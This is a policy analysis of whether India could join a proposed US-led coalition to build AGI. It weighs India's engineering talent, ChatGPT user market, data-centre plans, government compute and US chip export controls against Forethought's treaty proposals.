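# India as a Nonaligned Candidate for an Allied AGI Coalition

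## What is an allied AGI coalition, and why is India a hard case?

An allied AGI coalition is a proposed group of governments, led by the United States, that would jointly fund, build and oversee artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful mental work people do. No such coalition exists, but researchers have outlined versions of one. They argue that a government with sole control of AGI could come to dominate all others, and that a group of democracies could share the cost and keep a check on one another.

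India is the world's most populous country and its largest democracy, but neither an ally nor an adversary of the United States. During the Cold War it joined neither bloc, a policy called nonalignment. Today its governments work with rival powers at the same time and sign no binding alliance, a doctrine they call strategic autonomy. This makes India hard to place in any plan that sorts countries into allies and everyone else.

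### The basic terms

People who broadly agree on what AGI is still set its threshold differently. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI, defines AGI as AI that can match the best human performers in practically every kind of economically valuable mental work. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adds that the system must do the work more cheaply than the relevant humans. A system that matched the best human performers but cost more than they do would meet only the 2025 definition. This difference could matter a good deal in a treaty. Under the 2026 draft, members would have to replace their interim arrangement with a lasting one within five years of AGI's arrival, or by 2045 if that came sooner, and an expert committee would rule on when AGI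 had arrived if necessary.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Training one produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers stored in a file. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. A thief can copy the file without removing the original, and no government can recall the copy.

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. Chips are much harder to steal than files and much easier to count, which makes compute a convenient basis for rules. Forethought would require approval for any training run above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 32,000 years to reach that threshold, while 100,000 such chips running continuously at full speed would take about 116 days.

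Export controls are government rules that forbid the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners or require a license for it. In AI they have mostly covered chips and the machines that make chips, but in June 2026 the US government extended them to the use of models. B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) reports that Anthropic closed its users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most powerful models, within days of launching them on 9 June. Anthropic said that the US government, citing security, had demanded that no foreigner have access. A foreign customer can therefore lose access to a model even when no chips or weights are being transferred.

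### Does a joint AGI project exist?

Forethought defines an international AGI project as one to develop AGI that the governments of several countries sponsor and meaningfully oversee. Those governments would own the AI, whereas a treaty on testing would only let them oversee AI that belongs to someone else. In the version Forethought worked out, governments fund a common organisation, which hires one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the AGI. Members stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. The joint training runs would be perhaps three or ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt, in order to put the project well ahead of its rivals. It could then stop for a few months when something looks dangerous without being overtaken.

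Forethought lists several real drawbacks. More governments could mean more bureaucracy, which might make the project lose its lead or act incompetently at a critical moment. More participants could also make secrets harder to keep. Compared with well-regulated private companies, a single central project concentrates power and may slow innovation. Each new member, including India, would add some risk of a leak, so it would have to contribute enough to justify that risk.

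As of early December 2026, the closest thing to an allied AGI project is the European Future AI Initiative, a joint effort to work on frontier models. Seven countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) launched it with the European Commission on 2 December. According to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), it pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the initial funding as over €1 billion and the expected start as the second quarter of 2027. The initiative's purpose is to reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers, so it looks more like protection against American control than the start of an American-led coalition. Its initial funding is also small, roughly a thousandth of the $1 trillion that Forethought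 expects the largest single training run to cost by the end of the decade.

The American-led efforts of 2026 concern rules, access, supply chains and science, and none sets up a shared AGI laboratory. At the June summit of the G7, a forum of seven rich democracies that does not include India, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called for a US-led coalition. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) describes a group that would shape international rules and standards. The lunch where they proposed it produced no binding commitments. Pax Silica, which India joined in February 2026, is a State Department initiative on AI supply chains. In October, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision, a declaration on using "super intelligence" to speed up scientific discovery. India was not among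 them (IANS, *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push*, 2026).

Two larger groupings formed without the United States. In July, 29 countries including Russia and Brazil signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China presents as a vehicle for cooperation and global governance (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). In September, the leaders and ministers of 21 countries, with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release and for governments to consider a new international body to verify compliance. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists India among the countries that did not sign the September call, along with the United States, China, Britain, France and Japan.

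India's absence from the Kyoto and September lists is weak evidence of its alignment. A government can be missing from a list because it declined to sign, arrived late or was never invited. The two absences also show no consistent leaning toward or away from Washington, which led the Kyoto declaration but stayed out of the September one.

### What members would get, and what they would owe

A coalition can offer its members several separate benefits. The simplest is use of the models, usually through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model running on the developer's machines. Another is the right to buy frontier chips, which a country can use to run or train its own models. A member might also host some of the project's data centres, which would give it some physical control over the work. Forethought proposes placing half the computing power in the United States and half in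 other founding countries, and giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. These measures are meant to prevent any host from taking over the machines once they have produced AGI.

Under the same plan, founding members would also share custody of the weights, but only if the technology allows it. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock the whole. Members would receive a share of the profits and votes based on their investment, which would leave the United States with a majority.

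The plan for an allied AGI coalition is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to own and run a global satellite communications system. Forethought records that Intelsat's members got free access to all inventions, technical data and information, as well as satellite service and a return on their capital. The AGI plan does not list such access among its benefits to members, and the project itself would own the intellectual property. A country that joined mainly to learn how to build frontier models might therefore get dividends and chips but very little know-how.

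The draft treaty in Forethought's proposal sorts states into tiers, and most of the benefits stop at one tier or another:

| Benefit | Founding members | Other member states | Non-members in good standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of models | Yes | Yes | Yes, for models the project chooses to open |
| Share of profits | Yes, by investment | Yes, by investment | Yes, from a small reserved stake |
| Right to buy frontier chips | Yes | Yes | No |
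| Votes | Yes | Yes, by investment | No |
| Data centres on home soil | Yes | No | No |
| Part of the encrypted weights | Yes | No | No |

A non-member stays in good standing if it trains no AI model above the 10²⁷ threshold without permission and commits no cyberattacks or other aggression against members. In return, it also gets a promise that nobody will use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that falls out of good standing loses all these benefits, and members exclude it from AI-related trade.

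Apart from anything in this draft, splitting up the benefits makes practical sense because some are easier to revoke than others. A supplier can switch off API access in a day, as the June episode showed. It cannot easily take back chips it has delivered, but it can withhold the next generation. It cannot recover weights or technical knowledge once it has handed them over. A cautious government would probably offer a half-trusted partner the benefits it can revoke and keep back the rest, and the G7 discussed a similar approach in June. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) describes a potential scheme to let a limited number of "trusted partners" use American frontier models. Partners could use the models without a board seat or a share of the weights. It was only a discussion, but it suggests that governments already think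 of access as something they can grant by itself.

What members would owe is also a mixed list:

- Money, or goods and services in place of money.
- Security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the models.
- Limits on their own training. Above the threshold a member would need the project's approval, and it would have to accept oversight to verify that the new model could not meaningfully automate AI research.
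- Export controls of their own, since shutting a country out of AI-related trade works only if the members all do it.

The draft doesn't list political alignment as a duty, but the export controls imply it, because Forethought names China and Russia as countries the coalition might want to cut off. India's doctrine is to deal with everybody, so this may well be the hardest duty for India to accept. The limit on training gives it little reason to stay out, since a non-member that wants any of the benefits has to accept the same threshold.

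### Who gets named as a founder

Proposals differ on who should found an AGI project. A project modelled on the Manhattan Project would have the US government as its sole founder. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes that corporations with shareholders from many countries build AGI, without founding states. Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan names nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

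India is not among the nine. The first five are the Five Eyes countries, which already have arrangements for sharing sensitive intelligence. The other four are essential to making advanced chips, which gives them bargaining power. India meets neither criterion. It could still join later as an ordinary member, but the plan extends that invitation to all other countries, including China.

The list also reflects diplomacy. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its central role in the chip supply chain, to make Chinese participation more likely. Diplomatic convenience could presumably also justify adding a country with a weaker claim than Taiwan's. Forethought concedes that its founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control over AGI.

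Intelsat began small for a similar reason. The United States negotiated first with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia because a small group could agree faster and, as Forethought recounts, because it expected developing countries to accept its terms easily afterwards. It did so even though winning over the developing world was one of its main motives for building the system. Many developing countries did join, but it is much less clear whether India would be as easily persuaded to join an AGI coalition.

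India's absence from the list should not count for much. No government has adopted the plan, and *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents most of the work as a line of research that Forethought does not currently plan to pursue. The criteria deserve more attention than the names, because an American negotiator would plausibly ask first whether a country can keep secrets secure and has leverage over the chip supply, whoever drew up the list.

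### The case for India and the case against

The same proposal also gives reasons for the United States to want partners, and some of these suit India better. One is talent, and India has a very large number of engineers. Another is market access. Forethought lists the threat to close a market to American AI products as one source of leverage for other countries, and few markets are as large as India's. India's standing among developing countries might also weaken the charge that the coalition is a rich countries' club.

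The first argument against admitting India is that it refuses to join alliances. A coalition that requires its members to cut off common adversaries would require something close to the commitment India has declined to make since the Cold War. India also buys Russian arms, so it is unclear which American secrets could be kept safely near Russian equipment and the people who service it. This matters far more if India holds model weights than if it only uses a model over an API. Finally, India regulates where companies may keep certain kinds of data. These rules could hinder a project whose data centres and training runs cross borders, though they might equally be a reason to put some of the data centres in India.

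## How much engineering talent could India contribute?

India has millions of software engineers, tens of thousands of chip designers and perhaps a few hundred leading AI researchers. Official totals tend to combine these groups. In December 2025 the Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, credited India with 23% of the world's software engineering talent and 28% of its workforce in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. These shares are a poor guide to what India could add to an AGI project, which would probably need only thousands of people, many with rare skills.

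### Software engineers

Much of India's software workforce already works for foreign companies, many of which run global capability centres (GCCs), their own offices in India that do engineering and other work for the whole firm. *The GCC Value Orbit* (2026), by India's software industry association Nasscom and the consultancy Zinnov, estimates that 2,117 such centres employed 2.36 million people and brought in $98.4 billion in the 2026 financial year. More than 250,000 of them work on AI. According to Deccan Herald (2026), that is 28% of the AI staff in such centres worldwide, second only to the American share.

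Most of the quarter of a million AI professionals do different work from that of frontier laboratories, although their number seems large enough to staff every such laboratory several times over. Nasscom-Zinnov place India's strength in applications, engineering and chip design, and list research among the areas India has yet to master. They also sort the centres by level of responsibility. About 13% exist mainly to save money, 43% exist to deliver work reliably, and 39% run something from end to end. Only 5% help to lead the parent company's business.

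The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reached a similar view by sorting AI workers into a top tier that does cutting-edge research, a middle tier that develops applications, and a low tier that manages and implements projects. By most estimates, India's AI workers are mostly in the low tier, and employers complain that many engineering graduates are not ready for work.

Data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, suggest that India has many people who can work on AI software but relatively few projects that the rest of the world has taken up. India has the second-largest community of developers on the site, and the Carnegie Endowment cites a forecast that it will overtake the American one by 2028. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 2.5 million stars, which users give to projects they like, for Indian AI projects and 30 million for American ones.

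### Chip designers

India's claim is stronger in chip design. In Arab News' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI* (2026), Pranay Kotasthane of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, puts India's share of the world's chip-design talent at around 20%, or about 30,000 engineers who design some 3,000 chips a year. The government gives nearly the same share in Digital India's *India has emerged as a global hub for semiconductor design and R&D*.

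Although sources agree on the 20% share, the number of engineers is much less certain. Envisioning's *Semiconductor Design Ecosystem*, a weaker source, puts India's share of design work at 20–25% but the number of engineers at more than 100,000. If 30,000 engineers are a fifth of the world's total, the world has 150,000 chip designers, whereas 100,000 engineers at 20–25% would imply 400,000 to 500,000. The sources may be counting different jobs, or people may be repeating the 20% figure without measuring it again.

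Foreign companies depend on engineers in India. DW reports that thousands of people there design chips for Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Texas Instruments. Cadence, an American company that makes chip-design software, has about 4,800 staff in India, nearly a third of its workforce, according to Outlook Business. India is also the company's largest engineering base.

This probably doesn't give India the kind of leverage over the chip supply that earned the Netherlands and Japan a place on Forethought's list of founders. The Dutch government can refuse an export license for a machine that nobody else makes, whereas India's engineers mostly work on designs that belong to someone else. Ajai Chowdhry, a co-founder of the Indian computer company HCL, complained in Outlook Business that most of the country's design capacity serves global companies and that India rarely uses it for its own products.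 If the Indian government somehow stopped this work, American chip companies would suffer delays, but India would put its own engineers out of work and push the companies to move elsewhere.

India's pool of engineering talent is at least growing. TechInsights' *India's C2S Programme Signals a Structural Push in Semiconductor Design Talent* (2026) reports that a government scheme had trained over 67,000 participants at 305 institutions by February 2026. It had a budget of about $27 million, or roughly $400 per participant, so many of them presumably received an introduction to chip design rather than full professional training.

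### Frontier AI researchers

Estimates of India's research pool vary widely with the definition of a researcher. Stanford HAI uses data from Zeki, a company that identifies people outside China by their visible AI output, such as papers, datasets and models. On this broad measure, India ranks second, behind the United States and slightly ahead of Germany. Only 19% of the Indians in the data hold a PhD, compared with 42% of the Americans.

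The Economist used a much stricter test in *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026), counting lead authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference by the country where they work. NeurIPS is the largest and most prestigious conference in the field, and it accepted roughly a quarter of more than 21,000 submissions that year. Stanford HAI credited each year's 100 most-cited AI publications to every country with an author on the paper. Rajan Anandan of the venture capital firm Peak XV gave a rough estimate of the number of top researchers in Outlook Business' *India Needs 10,000–15,000 Top Tier AI Researchers to Win the Race*.

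| Measure | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People with visible AI output, 2025 | 50,460 | 220,520 |
| Anandan's estimate of top researchers | about 200 | about 3,000 |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 4 | 46 |
| Lead authors at NeurIPS, 2025 | 28 | 1,810 |

The United States leads India by about 4 to 1 on the broadest measure and 65 to 1 at NeurIPS, where India had as many lead authors as the United Arab Emirates. Indian institutions publish a lot of AI research but little of the work that other researchers cite most. Stanford HAI attributes 7.6% of the world's AI publications in 2024 to India and 7.3% to the United States, although it could not assign a country to 39% of them.

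Conference papers are an imperfect measure of frontier skill because, as The Economist points out, America's leading talent increasingly works in secretive laboratories that publish less. Correcting for this would probably widen the American lead. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) took affiliations directly from the papers at ICLR, a later leading conference. Outside the United States, China and Europe, it named universities in South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, Japan and the Emirates as significant contributors, but none in India.

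Part of the explanation is doctoral training. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that India and China each produce more graduates with AI-relevant bachelor's degrees than the United States, but only China also produces more PhDs. The other part is that many of the best Indian students leave the country.

### How many have left, and are they coming back?

The most useful figure on emigration, now four years old, comes from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). The report treated authors from the 2022 NeurIPS conference as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers and assigned each a country of origin by undergraduate degree. Four-fifths of those from India were abroad, down from nearly all in 2019.

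The Economist applied the same method to a random sample of 600 papers from 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. Half had begun their studies in China and 12% in the United States. Among authors at American institutions, about 35% had earned their first degree in China and another 35% in the United States. All other countries combined accounted for the remaining 30% or so. Indian graduates can therefore be an important part of America's research workforce, but a much smaller part than Chinese graduates.

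Researchers in other fields who leave India also tend to stay abroad. *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (2025) reconstructed the careers of 157,471 researchers with Indian affiliations. About 17% had started in India and moved abroad at least once, and 26.6% of those who moved came back. Those who moved came mainly from India's best institutions, including the Indian Institute of Science and the Indian Institutes of Technology.

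Some highly skilled Indians appear to have returned in 2025. BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) tracked online professional profiles and found that about 357,000 highly skilled people left India during the year while 132,000 arrived. Most of the arrivals came from the United States, Britain, the United Arab Emirates and Canada, which suggests they were largely Indians going home. India was also among the top three destinations for AI workers who moved between countries. But BCG counts anyone with at least one skill from a list that includes data science as an AI worker, so this group is far broader than the people who write NeurIPS papers.

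Zeki's data come closer to covering the researchers a coalition would want. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025) reports a Zeki forecast that India would go from losing AI talent to gaining it. The outflow shrank sharply, but Stanford HAI still shows India with the largest net loss of any country tracked in 2025, at about 17 people on a 12-month rolling average. Fewer departures could explain much of the change. Stanford HAI also reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 80% in the last year alone. A student who stays in Bengaluru because America has become less welcoming improves India's balance as much as a senior researcher who comes home, but would contribute much less to an AGI project.

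### What would membership add?

American companies can already hire Indian engineers in both India and the United States, so a coalition should count only the talent it would gain or keep by admitting India. In *Pax Silica membership positions India at the heart* (Singal 2026), two consultants cite India's engineering talent when explaining why the United States invited it into its supply-chain initiative. Their argument shows that the talent is valuable, but not that Washington needs a treaty to get it.

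Joining the coalition might add little to the work done inside India. Companies can already use the capability centres there to design chips, build applications and test models without an AGI treaty. Forethought's plan keeps the data centres and model weights with the founders, so ordinary membership would not bring the most sensitive work to India. Membership could matter more if Washington again restricts access to models by nationality, as it did in June 2026. A lasting restriction would leave Indian engineers without the best tools, and a treaty could exempt them.

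Security clearance is a stronger argument for membership. The United States normally clears only its own citizens, with limited exceptions for foreigners. If the government took over frontier research and demanded clearances, Indian citizens at American laboratories could lose their jobs. An agreement could let India vet its own nationals and have Washington accept the result. The Manhattan Project is a precedent. It admitted British scientists under a wartime agreement and relied on British vetting, but one of them, Klaus Fuchs, was passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Washington would need a lot of trust in India's vetting to take that risk again, and the agreement would help only people who have not become American citizens.

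The Indian government could not simply stop engineers from emigrating, because India's Supreme Court held in 1978 that personal liberty includes the right to travel abroad. The receiving country has more control, as the United States showed in 2025 when it imposed a fee on new H-1B work visas.

India can still make other destinations easier to reach. The European think tank interface expects more India-trained professionals to move to the EU because the recent EU–India trade agreement eases migration for technology workers. Delhi could also try to bring people back. The Carnegie Endowment recommends four to six AI research centres with globally competitive salaries. China has tried something similar, with salaries above $100,000 and generous grants. The Economist found that 28% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned by 2025, up from 12% in 2019, though a strong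 job market and family also drew them home. India lacks an AI industry on China's scale, so the same salaries would probably be less effective there. The ability to redirect talent gives India modest bargaining power, and it would take years to build.

### Is AI making the workforce less valuable?

All of this assumes that an AGI project will keep needing many engineers. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) draws on a securities filing in which Anthropic also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Lines of code are a crude measure of useful work, but if one person can direct and review that much code, whether a country can supply another 100,000 programmers matters far less than it did a few years ago.

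AI is also automating research, though less evenly. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks it gave them in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Expert researchers still have to choose the questions and catch the mistakes, and India has few to spare. Its largest pool of engineers does routine work, which has been automated the most. The Carnegie Endowment warned in February 2025 that many Indian engineering graduates might be unable to compete with AI at basic coding.

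The best reply is that companies still need people to put AI to use. A bank that buys a frontier model needs staff to connect it to old software, check its output and satisfy regulators. Kotasthane told Arab News that Indian firms could be "the global deployment engine for enterprise AI". The Press Information Bureau expects the capability centres to employ over 2.8 million people by 2030, almost a fifth more than in 2026. Yet Nasscom-Zinnov says redeployment of existing staff is replacing recruitment, which fits poorly with that forecast.

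I think the reply is right for the next few years, but it doesn't prove as much as India's advocates need. Deployment engineers would help a coalition sell and spread its models more than they would help it build AGI, and companies can hire them without giving India a vote. Once AGI arrives, it can do most of the deployment work, so Delhi would do better to bargain early if it wants to trade its engineers for influence over an AGI project.

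## What do India's market, computing power and money add?

India is now the largest market for ChatGPT by number of users, and companies have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres there. Both give India less bargaining power than they seem to, because most of the users probably pay little or nothing, and the chips in the data centres will stay under American export law.

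### How many Indians use American AI, and how many pay?

OpenAI said on 18 February 2026 that more than 100 million people in India used ChatGPT every week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ranked India second to the United States at the time. By November India had the most weekly users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026), which summarises an interview with Prabhjeet Singh, the head of OpenAI's Indian business. Singh said the number of Indian users had doubled since January. The total may therefore be near 200 million, but Singh did not give the January figure or the current one.

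India has more students on ChatGPT than any other country, according to *India is OpenAI’s biggest student market globally* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports that India is also Anthropic's second-largest market.

Revenue is much harder to estimate. OpenAI has not disclosed how many Indians pay, and Singh described turning users into subscribers as the company's challenge. In August 2025 OpenAI launched its Go plan in India for less than $5 a month. It then gave a free year of Go to Indians who signed up from 4 November 2025, according to the Chinese site DoNews (杨, 2026, *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场*). Google and Perplexity gave away their own paid plans through Indian mobile operators. In August 2026 OpenAI turned to advertising for Indian users on the free and Go tiers (Gupta, 2026, *ChatGPT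 to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*).

The same number of users can bring in much less revenue in India than in the United States. If 5% of 100 million Indian users paid $5 a month, OpenAI would earn roughly $300 million a year. If 5% of 100 million American users paid for its $20 plan, it would earn roughly $1.2 billion.

### Why is a large market leverage?

A market gives a government leverage if suppliers want access to it and the government can credibly threaten to close it. The free subscriptions suggest that American companies badly want Indian users, presumably because they expect those users to pay later. India has also shown that it can shut foreign companies out. In June 2020, after a deadly clash on the Chinese border, it banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps, and TikTok lost some 200 million users almost overnight.

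Banning American AI would hurt India far more than banning TikTok did. TikTok's users moved to Instagram and YouTube, with little effect on the economy. An Indian company that lost ChatGPT and Claude would have to use Chinese models or weaker domestic ones, and the foreign firms that employ millions of Indian engineers would have a reason to move work elsewhere. Smaller threats, such as a tax on AI subscriptions or a preference for Indian suppliers in government contracts, are more credible, but only to a point. India dropped its 6% tax on foreign online advertising in April 2025, while Washington was threatening tariffs.

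If India shut out OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the pressure would also fall on those companies before it reached the US government. They might lobby for India, but at today's prices they would lose more growth than income.

### Which data centres exist, and which are promises?

The companies' largest commitments from 2025 and 2026, with Reliance's earlier plan for Jamnagar, are these:

| Company | Amount | Site, power and timetable |
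|---|---|---|
| Google | $15 billion | Visakhapatnam, about 1 gigawatt (GW), 2026–2030 |
| Microsoft | $17.5 billion | Hyderabad and other sites, 2026–2029 |
| Amazon | $35 billion, for all its Indian businesses | Several sites, by 2030 |
| Reliance | $110 billion | Jamnagar, 1 GW at first, and other sites, over seven years |
| Adani | $100 billion | Several sites, up to 5 GW, by 2035 |
| Yotta | Over $2 billion | More than 20,000 Nvidia chips |
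| Larsen & Toubro, with Nvidia | Not disclosed | About 1 GW |
| Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), with OpenAI as first customer | Not disclosed | 100 megawatts (MW), possibly 1 GW later |

The amounts add up to about $280 billion, but this sum is unreliable because Amazon's figure includes warehouses and deliveries, and some of the money may be counted twice, since Adani is Google's partner in Visakhapatnam. Most of the money has also only been promised. At the end of 2025, India's data centres had a combined capacity of roughly 1.5 GW, and most of them did ordinary computing. In November 2026, Business Standard's *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI* (2026) still described Yotta's purchase and Larsen & Toubro's venture as announcements, and OpenAI's first 100 MW at TCS was still a plan.

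Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, published in October 2026, attributes India's AI compute boom to a 20-year tax holiday and to the cheap land, cheap power and low import duties offered by Indian states. It also concludes that India is building AI compute faster than it can use it, which makes the later stages of these plans doubtful unless foreign customers use the extra capacity.

India should have enough electricity for the first few sites. A 1 GW data centre running constantly uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, less than half a percent of what India generates. Getting clean, steady power to the right place is harder. Indian solar panels produce about a fifth of their rated output on average, so each gigawatt of round-the-clock demand needs roughly 5 GW of panels, plus storage. In 2025, grid operators in Rajasthan had to cut solar output because new transmission lines were not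 ready.

### How much compute does the Indian government have?

The government supplies computing power mainly through the IndiaAI Mission, which it launched in 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,372 crore, or a little over $1 billion. Private companies buy graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, and the government subsidises startups' and researchers' use of them. The companies had committed over 38,000 GPUs by June 2026, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. The first bidding round supplied 18,693 of these, including 12,896 Nvidia H100s, a model from 2022 (Business Standard, *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). A later round is to add another 10,000.

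Elon Musk's company xAI had about 230,000 Nvidia chips at its Colossus data centre in Memphis by mid-2025, six times the Indian total, and newer American sites are larger still. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 equalled more than 15 million H100s. The Mission's share would be about a quarter of 1% if all its chips were as fast as an H100, but some are slower. Adding Yotta's 20,000 newer chips, each worth perhaps two or three H100s, would still leave the share well below 1%.

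The Mission's chips could not easily train a frontier model either. Running at a full speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 38,000 of them would need about ten months to reach the threshold of 10²⁷ operations in Forethought's plan. They would also have to work as one machine, but they are spread among more than a dozen companies.

The government has allotted very little of this capacity. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects by August. All 38,000 chips running day and night would use that up in about ten days. An official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", although an H100 costs only about Rs 140 ($1.50) an hour. A month later the same newspaper reported that Indian founders found GPUs hard to get. Both could be true if the founders want newer chips than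 the Mission offers, or more of them at once.

To keep the suppliers profitable, the government plans to buy five years of GPU time in the latest round and let them sell spare capacity worldwide. That capacity would probably add little to a coalition short of compute, because the Mission's entire five-year budget is about equal to Nvidia's average daily revenue, at its July 2026 rate of $96 billion a quarter.

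### Can India make its own chips?

India does not manufacture cutting-edge chips at scale, as India's World's *India Joins Pax Silica* notes, and its current projects will not change that. Organiser's *India unveils 12 semiconductor projects worth Rs. 1.64lakh crore* (2026) puts the whole programme at about $17 billion. More than half of that is for one factory that Tata is building at Dholera in Gujarat. The factory is designed to make 28-nanometre and older chips, which go into cars and appliances. Nvidia's AI chips are made on much more advanced lines at TSMC in Taiwan.

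Most of the other projects package and test chips. The American company Micron, for example, packages and tests memory chips at Sanand, also in Gujarat. Packaging could become valuable to a coalition because AI chips need an advanced form of it that places memory right beside the processor, and capacity for it has been scarce. But TSMC does most of that work too, and Indian plants would first have to learn it.

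The government was still finalising a roadmap for an Indian GPU in November 2026, as Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* reports. India has the engineers to design one but would need a foreign factory to make it, so the project would reduce India's dependence on Nvidia without giving it control of its GPU supply.

### Who controls an American chip in India?

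India physically controls any data centre on its soil. It can cut the power, change the taxes or send in the police. But the operator decides who uses the chips, and in the largest foreign projects that operator is an American company. Even inside Yotta's Indian-owned cluster, Nvidia will run its own cloud service under a four-year deal worth over $1 billion.

American export law also applies to the chips after the sale, whoever owns them. If India seized a data centre, it would have working machines for a few years, but Washington could deny it spare parts, software updates and the next generation of chips. India would also scare off everyone else who planned to build there. Seizure is therefore more useful as a threat to deter a coalition from breaking its promises than as a way to acquire compute.

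In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its chip controls to the customers of data centres. The new rule is meant to stop companies from renting abroad the chips they may not import (BIS 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers anywhere need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Those countries include Russia, so the rule could matter to India's relations with Moscow as well as Beijing.

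Compute counts as significant at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. Yotta's planned cluster would have more than 25 times as many chips, and they are newer than the H100. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, concludes that the limit covers almost any AI data centre.

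The rule would be difficult to avoid. It counts linked data centres as one, so an operator can't get around it by dividing a large Chinese customer among several sites. An operator that takes on such a customer later also needs a licence, even if the chips have changed owners since the original sale. Data centres that already served these customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

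The same rule is less strict on India than on some of its competitors. It requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The four Asian countries had acted as transshipment networks, according to an expert in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026). The Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026) suggests that India could become a data-centre hub as a result.

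The opening is probably narrower than that. Garcia Herrero points out that Chinese firms dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia. An Indian data centre needs a licence to serve them too. American companies have little reason to move, because they are exempt from the new shipping licences as long as monthly reports are filed. That leaves customers who are neither Chinese nor American. These limits also seriously weaken India's plan to sell its spare GPU time to anyone in the world. Nvidia's chip sellers are already warning cloud companies not to rent to Chinese firms, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* (2026).

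India could also lose its lighter treatment. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it could respond with new licence rules or import restrictions. Washington can therefore impose many of the controls that a coalition treaty would require on Indian data centres without giving India anything in return.

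### What would a coalition lack without India?

The coalition would have only slightly less computing power without India, because the chips belong to companies that could install them in any friendly country with enough electricity. India's tax breaks might still make the project cheaper, and its sites would help if American grids ran short of power.

India's public money would also add little. The IndiaAI Mission's budget is about a thousandth of the $1 trillion that Forethought expects the largest training run to cost by 2030. After the June 2026 cut-off of American models, some Indians proposed a fund of Rs 500 billion a year, or about $5 billion. If India invested a full year of that fund in a trillion-dollar project that allocated votes by investment, it would get about half a percent of the votes. Reliance and Adani have far more to spend, but they have promised it to their own businesses.

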